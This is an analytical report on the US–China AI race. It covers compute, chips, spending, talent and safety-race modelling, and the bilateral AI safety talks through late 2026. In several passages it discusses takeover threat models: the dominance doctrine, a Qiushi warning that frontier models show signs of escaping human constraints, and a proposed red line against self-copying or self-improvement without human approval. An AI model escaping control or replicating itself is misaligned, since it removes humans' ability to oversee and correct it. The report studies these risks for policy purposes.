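Wang's estimate of six to nine months is fair for general ability. The American lead was probably nearer five months in July 2026, but Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger models in the autumn. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that the gap was two to three months. That is believable for coding and everyday use, but tests that developers could not prepare for do not support it more broadly.

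### Computing power and chips

Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The US share is about seven times China's, which matches Wang's ratio. Epoch estimates the total from chip companies' earnings reports, other disclosures and analysts' figures (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*). It uses customs records to work out where the chips went.

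*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an older source whose figures still circulate, gave the United States 75 per cent of AI supercomputing power and China 15 per cent. It covered only the large systems its researchers could find. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats such figures for China as a lower bound, because China discloses little about its data centres.

Smuggling is the largest known source of error in estimates of China's compute. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought chips equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, and that these made up about a third of the country's compute. China's total would then be about two million H100-equivalents, or about 12 per cent of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI estimates for the world. This would cut the American lead to about six times. The smuggling estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6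 million.

Customs records also leave out chips that Chinese labs rent in other countries. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. Counting rented chips could reduce the American lead to between four and five times. But the 600,000 H200s sitting in Hong Kong in November would greatly increase a count based on deliveries, though no lab could use them there.

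A country's total computing power also doesn't show how much its leading labs have. Epoch AI found that most of the world's AI compute probably goes elsewhere, such as to cloud companies' own services and their smaller customers. Counts of data centres, such as Stanford HAI's figure of 5,427 for the United States, are even less useful because data centres vary enormously in size. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

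World AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a sevenfold US lead equals about 20 months of growth, yet Chinese models are much less than 20 months behind. Chinese labs therefore get more from each chip, copy what others have discovered, or both.

China is furthest behind in making chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and about 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. These percentages are low even though Huawei planned to make 750,000 chips, because Epoch compares computing power rather than the number of chips. The 2028 forecast could prove wrong if Chinese memory improves quickly. Both figures compare only two companies, so they leave out Cambricon and other Chinese makers. Most of Nvidia's chips come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, so the American lead is in designing chips and securing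 supplies of them.

### Why spending totals mislead

American private investment in AI is 23 times China's, according to The Next Web. Caixin Global gives the American figure as $285.9 billion, which implies about $12 billion for China. These figures count money that investors put into AI companies. They leave out what established companies spend on their own data centres and most of what governments spend. This is why the Chinese total can be smaller than the nearly $18 billion a year that Alibaba alone planned to invest (about $53 billion over three years).

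Measured by capital spending, the United States was ahead by roughly four or five times in 2025. Bank of America estimated in the middle of that year that China's AI capital spending for 2025 would be 600 to 700 billion yuan ($84–98 billion), including about 400 billion yuan from government. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent roughly $400 billion. The American total is too high for AI because it includes Amazon's warehouses, and some of the data centres are abroad.

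No comparable Chinese total exists for 2026. A few companies account for most of the American capital spending, and they publish their figures every quarter. Chinese spending is spread over internet companies, state-owned telephone companies, provinces, cities and investment funds. China Mobile, for example, planned to spend 37.3 billion yuan ($5 billion) on computing in 2025. Some of these sums overlap. When a city pays half of a start-up's computing bill, the same money can appear in the city's AI budget and in the start-up's costs, and then help pay for a data centre that a state company has already counted in its own spending.

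Prices also differ between the two countries. Land, construction and engineers usually cost less in China, but computing power costs more there if the buyer has to pay a smuggler's mark-up or use weaker domestic chips. American spending includes Nvidia's very large profit margin. Computing power is therefore a better measure than spending for comparing what labs can do, even though smuggled chips are hard to count.

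### Electricity

Wang writes that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against roughly 200 in the United States. Official Chinese figures make China's total plausible. They show capacity rising from about 2,200 gigawatts at the end of 2020 to about 3,350 at the end of 2024, with more than 540 added in 2025. That is a gain of close to 1,700 gigawatts in five years, not counting any growth in 2026.

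Capacity figures exaggerate the difference, because much of China's new capacity is solar and wind, which produce well below their maximum most of the time. In 2024 China generated a little more than twice as much electricity as America. Even so, China has ample power for AI. If each of the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents needed two kilowatts, including cooling, together they would use 34 gigawatts, a small fraction of the capacity China added in one year.

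National totals also don't show whether power is available where a company wants to build. American developers can wait years for a grid connection, and some have installed their own gas turbines. But a Chinese lab with plenty of electricity still cannot train a larger model if it has too few chips. Cheap power helps it mainly by making less efficient Chinese chips affordable to run.

### Researchers

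The most detailed international count of AI researchers is old. MacroPolo, a research group in Chicago, tracked researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among those in roughly the top fifth of the field, 47 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 18 per cent in the United States. But 42 per cent worked in the United States and 28 per cent in China. In 2019, 59 per cent had worked in the United States and 11 per cent in China.

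China therefore trains more of these researchers, and a growing share of them work there. Fudan University's summary of the 2026 Stanford report also describes a notable decline in America's ability to attract AI talent. Wang still thinks the United States has the advantage, because high pay, strong colleagues and abundant compute draw many Chinese researchers to American labs.

Conference papers are becoming a worse guide to AI talent because frontier labs now publish little about their best work. They also leave out the engineers who keep large training runs going. A 2025 Hoover Institution study found that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked outside China, so a Chinese lab can reach the frontier without relying mainly on people who return from America.

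### Revenue

China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in July 2026 and OpenAI's at $40 billion in August (Evli's *Do Chinese AI models threaten Anthropic?* (2026)), so the six Chinese companies together probably earned around $10 billion a year.

The two American revenue figures are calculated differently. When a customer buys through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price, while OpenAI counts only its own share (Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*). Nearly half of Anthropic's sales in the first half of the year came this way, so the difference is large.

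Chinese AI revenue is harder to isolate. Bamboo Works' *Where China's AI models really make money* explains that Chinese developers earn much of their income from cloud services and projects for individual clients. Comparing only subscriptions and model access would miss this income. Epoch includes it, but has to estimate how much of Alibaba's cloud income, for example, comes from AI.

Revenue also understates how much Chinese models are used, because they are cheap. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin measures AI use in businesses, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handle about 75 per cent of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the American cost. If all Chinese AI cost a fifth as much for the same work, a tenth of the revenue would represent half as much work. But companies also use revenue to pay for their next models. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's bill for computing power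 and related infrastructure at close to $10 billion for July to September 2026 alone, about as much as the six Chinese companies earned from AI in a year.

### Robots in factories

China installed nearly nine times as many industrial robots as the United States in 2024. Chinese factories had more than two million robots in use, according to the International Federation of Robotics, which collects its data mainly from robot makers and national associations. The figures do not show whether a robot uses AI, so they are weak evidence that China already uses AI more successfully in its factories.

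### What explains the differences

The economic system explains the gap in finance better than it explains any other gap. An American lab that lost more than $8 billion in a year could still raise tens of billions of dollars from investors hoping for much larger gains. Wang adds that Chinese founders remember what happened to Jack Ma. But private markets alone can't explain the gap, because Europe has private ownership, well-trained researchers and access to Nvidia's chips, and its labs are further behind than China's. The United States also has a group of very profitable technology companies that had built large cloud businesses before ChatGPT appeared. This advantage is partly a head start, which a huge home market of customers who pay for software helped to create.

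China is weak in chip production mainly because of foreign controls on chipmaking tools and a late start. The think tank IFP argues that Huawei and other Chinese companies cannot produce AI chips at scale because of the tool controls. Heavy state spending on chips since 2014 has not overcome these obstacles or closed the gap. The gap in total compute has more causes. Export controls widened it, but Chinese companies also planned to spend less, and Beijing kept out chips that Washington had approved.

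China's lead in electricity is the strongest argument for its system. State-owned power companies and grid operators can build ahead of demand, while an American project needs approval from several authorities and a customer who will pay. But China also needed more power every year because it was industrialising, while American demand hardly grew between the late 2000s and the early 2020s. China's lead in robots likewise owes a great deal to its large manufacturing industry, which existed long before AI Plus.

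Chinese labs' revenue is low partly because their home market is smaller, as Chinese companies generally pay less for software than American ones. Local governments also encouraged a large number of competing labs, which has helped to keep prices down.

The American lead in models is small compared with the differences in money and chips, and none of the measures here isolates the effect of the economic system on that lead. Chinese labs have come within months of the frontier with far less compute, so neither private American finance nor Chinese planning seems essential for building a very good model. American capital and chips help much more with building the best model and serving it to hundreds of millions of people.

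## Whether the two countries are in a race, and what racing does to safety

A lead of a few months is very valuable if the first country to build a certain kind of AI wins everything. Otherwise, it is mainly a commercial advantage. A lab that believes it must come first also has a reason to test less and release sooner, which puts safety at risk.

### One race with one winner

The Trump administration describes AI as a contest that one country will win. When a reporter asked Trump on 13 September 2026 whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, he answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). He also said that winning would help address the risks.

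The fullest argument for this view comes from people who have worked in the labs. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "dominance doctrine". The argument begins with AI systems doing most of the research needed to build better ones. The leading country's models would then improve faster than its rival's, so even a small lead would keep growing. The leader could use its models to develop weapons, such as drone swarms or missile defences good enough to make a rival's nuclear weapons useless. It could then easily disarm its rivals and stop their AI programmes. The race is for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that if progress suddenly accelerated, "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

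The best evidence for the first step is that AI already does part of the labs' own work. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that the large role of coding agents in AI engineering may be an early stage of this feedback. But the dominance doctrine is still a forecast. If the feedback were already strong, the American lead should have been growing. By Epoch AI's measure, the gap instead varied between four and 14 months from 2023 to 2025, and Kimi K3 then fit the existing Chinese trend.

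Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions whether there is a finish line, and points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because supporters of the doctrine expect the leader to use its advantage to stop others from catching up, which the United States did not do to the Soviet Union in the 1940s.

### Several contests at once

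Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the two countries are competing in several areas and that a lead in one does not carry over to the others. He expects American companies to keep their lead in the most advanced services, and Chinese companies to spread cheaper technology worldwide and put AI into machines and factories. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races, including one to use AI in national security and one to use it throughout the economy. Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, sees no "clear end point" and would rather speak of winning the AI future.

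Some analysts go further and argue that the two governments want different things. Ryan Hass, Kyle Chan and R. David Edelman discuss the countries' separate strategies in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*. Chan has described Chinese developers as competing on efficiency, adoption and physical uses of AI. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that Beijing treats AI as infrastructure while Washington fixates on the best models.

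The measurements support Kahl's claim that the two countries have different strengths, since the United States has more computing power and China has more electricity and factory robots. They are weaker evidence that the countries have different goals, because a lab that cannot get enough chips will work on efficiency whatever it wants to build.

### Who gains from the story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, makes the stronger claim, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper he co-wrote, gives many examples. In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars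 of public money to compete with it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In its advice on the 2025 AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules. Soon after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

The AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, calls the arms-race story a critical asset for American AI companies because it brings them government patronage. That is well supported, but companies can benefit from the story even if it is true. They have also used it to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic cites competition with China as a reason to withhold chips, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Their use of the story is better evidence of how companies lobby in Washington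 than of what anyone in China intends.

### What Chinese founders and officials have said

The main Chinese policies say little about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Transformer points out that the AI Plus policy does not mention it and the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for it. The state planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Beijing has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a state-led attempt to build AGI would require.

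Some evidence points the other way. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making group, told officials to attach importance to developing AGI, and the next month the city of Beijing published measures to promote it. But the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so these statements may refer to something less ambitious than the English term suggests.

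Founders have been much more direct. Liang Wenfeng said in a 2023 interview that DeepSeek would pursue AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, made AGI his company's primary objective in February 2025, and that September he called it a step towards superintelligence. Transformer counters that Chinese labs invest far less than American ones. Zhipu, for example, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But low spending is poor evidence of low ambition when a lab cannot buy the chips it wants.

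Some prominent Chinese scientists doubt the American method. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, believes true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. But scientists can disagree about how to reach AGI and still want to reach it first.

Several leading Chinese labs are therefore trying to build AGI, but there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has a crash programme to build it before the United States does. It could have a secret one, though Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that such a project would probably be too large to hide. Rendall and colleagues also find no clear sign that China is racing to superintelligence, but warn that it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way.

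### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how a race affects safety. Each team has a capability *c*, between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

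A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ.

1. If the follower lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability *s*. The follower can therefore expect *s*(1 − *e*).
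2. To win, the follower must make up the difference by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It values its own success at 1, so it can expect about *s* − Δ.
3. The follower gains nothing by doing this as long as *s* − Δ is no more than *s*(1 − *e*). That simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader also wants its AI to work, so it takes as much care as it can without tempting the follower to overtake it. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the leader's safety level is min(1, Δ/*e*), as in the paper.

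With a lead of Δ = 0.2 and *e* = 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The follower's expected payoff is 0.2 whether it stays behind (0.4 × 0.5) or overtakes (0.4 − 0.2), so it has no reason to cut its safety. With the same lead and *e* = 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. The leader chooses complete safety only when its lead is at least as large as *e*.

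This is the best case, and it assumes that the follower sees the leader's choice and responds to it. If both teams choose at the same time, any safety level for the leader between Δ and Δ/*e* can be stable, depending on how careful the leader expects the follower to be.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when teams' capabilities are random. The table uses their formulas with μ = 1, so the most a team can gain from skill equals what it gains by dropping every precaution.

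| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams mean more risk in all of these cases, except when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

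Teams are safest when they do not know where they stand, because they cannot tell whether a small cut in safety would win the race. Armstrong and colleagues summarise this as more information bringing more danger, but their own formulas show an exception. When enmity is 0.5, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own.

The model greatly simplifies competition by assuming one race with one winner, in which every precaution slows a competitor down. In practice, some safety work also makes a product more reliable, which helps to sell it.

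Other models, with different assumptions, give gloomier results. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. By that measure, a country that pauses alone always loses, but the measure leaves out the possibility of a disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a catastrophe, but because both countries would suffer it, the risk cancels out of each one's decision, leaving only the fear of coming second. The models differ mainly in whether one country's caution makes a disaster less likely. If it does, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, even a selfish country has some reason to be careful.

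### How each system might change the numbers

Nobody has measured enmity or safety on the model's scales, so applying the model to the United States and China is inference, not an empirical finding.

China's local subsidies have produced many competing labs, while American money has gone mostly to a few. But a lab far behind the leader puts little pressure on it, and for much of 2026 a leading American lab's closest rival was another American lab. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among companies and one between the superpowers. American labs probably mind losing to each other less than losing to China, but the gaps between them are smaller. With a lead of 0.05 over a domestic rival and an enmity of 0.25, the leader's safety would be only 0.2. Competition at home could therefore make American labs careless even if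 China were years behind.

Both countries are closer to the model's case of full information than to its case of ignorance. Anyone can test an open-weight Chinese system or a commercial American one, although labs may keep stronger systems to themselves. More secrecy might lower the risk in the model, but it would make it harder for either country to check that the other was keeping a promise to slow down.

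The model also gives every team the same enmity, *e*, but the two countries may feel different degrees of it. In the derivation above, the follower's enmity limits how safe the leader can be, because the leader is trying not to tempt the follower. An American leader therefore has to guess how much China would mind losing. Suppose the true figure is 0.5 but American labs believe it is 1. They would choose a safety level of 0.2 when they could have chosen 0.4, raising the chance of disaster from 60 to 80 per cent. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that Americans exaggerate China's intentions, the exaggeration could do harm in this way even if China never joined the race.

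A government can also slow its own labs. If it set a minimum safety level for all of them, they could no longer gain on each other by cutting precautions below that level, and the country could use more of its lead over foreign rivals for safety. China already has a permanent procedure for checking public chatbots, and the founders of its labs have strong reasons to obey officials. The United States showed with Fable 5 that it can stop a model within hours. Neither government has used these powers to set a general limit on dangerous capabilities, and a government that owns shares in its labs may be reluctant to do so.

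### Would a larger American lead buy time for safety?

Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it, for example by spending extra months on alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. His argument holds in the model if nothing else changes. With *e* at 0.5, raising Δ from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.6.

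But the measures that extend a country's lead may increase enmity. If export controls raised Δ to 0.3 and *e* to 0.9, the leader's safety would fall to 0.33. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that American efforts to hold China back could provoke conflict and damage work on a global framework for AI safety. Katzke and Futerman add that a prize big enough to justify racing would also give the losing country a reason to attack before the winner could claim it. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may be too sceptical of superintelligence to start such a war, but they don't rule it out.

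A lead also gives labs only a limited amount of extra time. Suppose American labs are five months ahead and halve their pace while Chinese labs keep theirs. Chinese labs would catch up after ten months, during which American labs would have made five months' worth of normal progress. The slowdown would have gained American labs five months, the same as their lead. They might gain more if Chinese labs depend on copying American models, because Chinese progress would then slow too. Nobody knows whether five months would be enough.

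Individual companies have sometimes given up part of a lead for safety. Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and won much of the consumer market. OpenAI also spent months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023.

Other promises did not last. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on how to control superintelligence. It broke up the team in May 2024 after both leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. American labs had a bigger lead over Chinese ones then than in 2026, so they had more time to spend on safety.

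These companies mostly gave up their advantage to other American companies. There is no clear case of the United States deliberately giving up any of its lead over China for the sake of safety. The closest examples are the government's interventions over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, but officials were worried about hacking and foreign access, and each delay lasted less than three weeks.

Many people in the labs now want to slow down. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking Washington to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). On 12 September Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Altman and Musk publicly agreed. But Amodei would slow down only to the extent that China could not catch up,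 according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026).

Trump rejected the idea the next day, and Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) found Congress divided and inactive. Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models that autumn, and outsiders cannot tell whether the companies had delayed them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that no lab thinks it can slow down alone without falling behind. A larger lead over China would not solve that problem for Anthropic if OpenAI were just behind it.

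### Fear of China as an argument against regulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) identifies and rejects three promises behind the claim that a country must give up safety rules to win the race. The first is that moving faster will produce a lasting lead. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. Such percentages understate the gap, and American labs have stayed ahead by repeatedly building better models. But his main point holds when the lead is measured in months, because Chinese labs usually match a particular American model within a year. A country that permanently abandons a safety rule therefore gets only a temporary advantage.

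The second promise is that deregulation speeds up innovation. Abiri argues that good rules often help companies, and credits environmental standards with creating the carmakers Tesla and BYD. Chinese AI is a closer comparison. Public chatbots in China often wait months for registration, yet Chinese labs have stayed within months of the frontier, so checks before release don't prevent a country from competing. Rules on research inside the labs could slow innovation more, but we can learn little about their effect from China because its registration system exempts such research.

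The third promise is greater national security. Abiri argues that deregulation would make it easier for adversaries to spread disinformation, for small groups to build biological weapons and, later, for labs to release AGI that nobody can control. This is his strongest argument if the rules reduce those dangers, which a rule that mainly regulates political speech would not do.

American companies have used competition with China as an argument against regulation. In 2024 a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but mainly because it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six Senate hearings on AI oversight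 from 2023 and 2024. The witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and participants described some forms of regulation as infeasible or even anti-American.

Warnings that regulation will make America lose to China do not always succeed. Supporters of the 2025 proposal to stop states from regulating AI gave this warning, but the Senate rejected the proposal almost unanimously, and California and New York later passed laws on frontier models. Politicians also sometimes use China to justify decisions they have already made. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety reporting on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks then cited R1 as proof that Trump had been right, although the model could hardly have influenced the decision.

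There is less evidence that the deregulation is mutual. China dropped its plan for a general AI law in 2025, but it kept its registration rules and added labelling rules. American policy may still weaken the people in China who want stricter rules. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China. If Singer and Sheehan are right that Beijing loosens its control when it feels behind, a growing American lead could also make guardrails harder to argue for.

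## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI safety, and what stands in the way

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. They had not agreed to limit what any lab may train or release. The two governments had published no jointly signed text on AI, so the record consists mostly of separate statements, which do not always match.

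### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both described the meeting as constructive, but it led to no joint statement or shared project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. White House and State Department officials led the American team and raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese team and protested against American restrictions on chips.

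American writers mostly blame a mismatch between the delegations. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write that American technical experts faced Chinese political officials, so the discussion drifted towards trade. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) adds that the Chinese side hoped to get export controls lifted. Better-matched teams might have helped, but the dispute over chips was about policy, and Chinese engineers would probably have arrived with the same instructions.

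Six months later, at a summit in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country's restraint depended on the other's. Each already thought the policy wise, and officials negotiated only when and how to announce it. The statement covers only the final decision, so both countries remain free to use AI in the warning systems and war plans that shape it.

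### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, 2026

The Trump administration showed little interest in resuming the talks until April 2026, when Anthropic held back its Mythos model because of its hacking ability. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May, and on 19 May China's foreign ministry announced that they had agreed to a government dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Trump was less committed, telling Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was "a little hard" to propose them while the two countries were competing.

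The first session took place in New York on 20 September, during the eighth round of trade talks. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Bessent then told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on an emergency hotline and that he hoped to reach a shared view of the main risks, such as runaway agents (the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*).

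Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September. Afterwards both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House also said the leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese list of outcomes, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses the term AI. It adds that the two militaries want to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

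Days earlier, CNN had reported that an American military analyst used a chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East (cited in Wang Zhiyuan, 2026, *中美AI具体谈了什么？*). The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had already taken off for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report on the ship and stopped the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter. The leaders had agreed to the dialogue in May, before CNN's story appeared, but the story may have made the dialogue seem more urgent.

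In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command (Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026)). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)), which would be the most important result so far.

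China's account does not confirm this. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only that Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Bessent's wording also shifted from "any military decisions" to "major" actions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The wording could permit almost anything the two militaries already do, because even an officer who approves hundreds of AI-selected targets a day is involved in each strike.

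| Date and place | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | AI risks | Talks with separate statements and no agreement |
| November 2024, Lima | Human control of nuclear weapons | Both leaders affirmed it; not binding |
| May 2026, Beijing | A new dialogue | China announced it; American officials confirmed it informally |
| 20 September 2026, New York | First session of the new dialogue | Took place within the trade talks |
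| 24 September 2026, Washington | Regular dialogue and incident channel | Both governments announced them; no published rules |
| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | Humans in military decisions | Bessent reported it; Xinhua's account does not mention it |

Both governments had promised another session of the dialogue in November. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention that session, and it is unclear whether officials held it separately. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

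### Why trade officials are in charge

In 2024 diplomats and security officials ran the talks. In mid-2026 Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, was rumoured to be leading for China, but the job went to He, who also handles trade. The change has practical advantages, because Bessent and He meet often, speak for their leaders and have maintained the trade truce. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the September summit produced no major breakthrough, but that analysts valued the working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating.

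Neither man, however, runs the agencies that examine AI models. The main one in China is the internet regulator, and in the United States they are the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre. If those agencies do not send specialists, the Geneva mismatch could recur, with two political delegations and nobody to discuss the technology.

Trade officials may also be tempted to bargain over safety as they do over soybeans or tariffs. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said in September that chip controls were not on the agenda. But Chinese officials discuss safety with Bessent, whose Treasury helped to write the November rule restricting their labs' remote access to chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists those curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington among the threats to better relations. The AI dialogue could end if the truce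 collapses.

### The Qiushi essay and China's world body

In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

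Party journals do not print such warnings carelessly, and the Qiushi essay gives officials who want stricter rules something to cite. It also weakens the American argument that talks are pointless because Beijing does not take these risks seriously. However, the essay is not a government decision, and labs do not have to follow it. It also helps the case for global institutions that China would like to lead.

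China's preferred forum is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in Shanghai in July 2025 and which gained its 29 founding members a year later. Beijing says AI rules should rest on broad consensus, with the United Nations at the centre. This would give developing countries a voice and prevent Washington and its allies from writing the rules alone. China has its own reason to fear exclusion, since the network of national AI safety institutes that the United States helped launch in November 2024 did not include it.

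Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The United States is therefore very unlikely to join a Shanghai-based body for now. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep the Chinese body and any rival American coalition separate from the bilateral talks. That seems sensible, because the two governments can compare test results without first agreeing on who should govern AI for everyone else.

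### Experts and employees

Unofficial talks have gone further than official ones. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have discussed AI and national security since 2019. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI and Anthropic had met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in 2023. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao and the Canadian Yoshua Bengio, met in Beijing and proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

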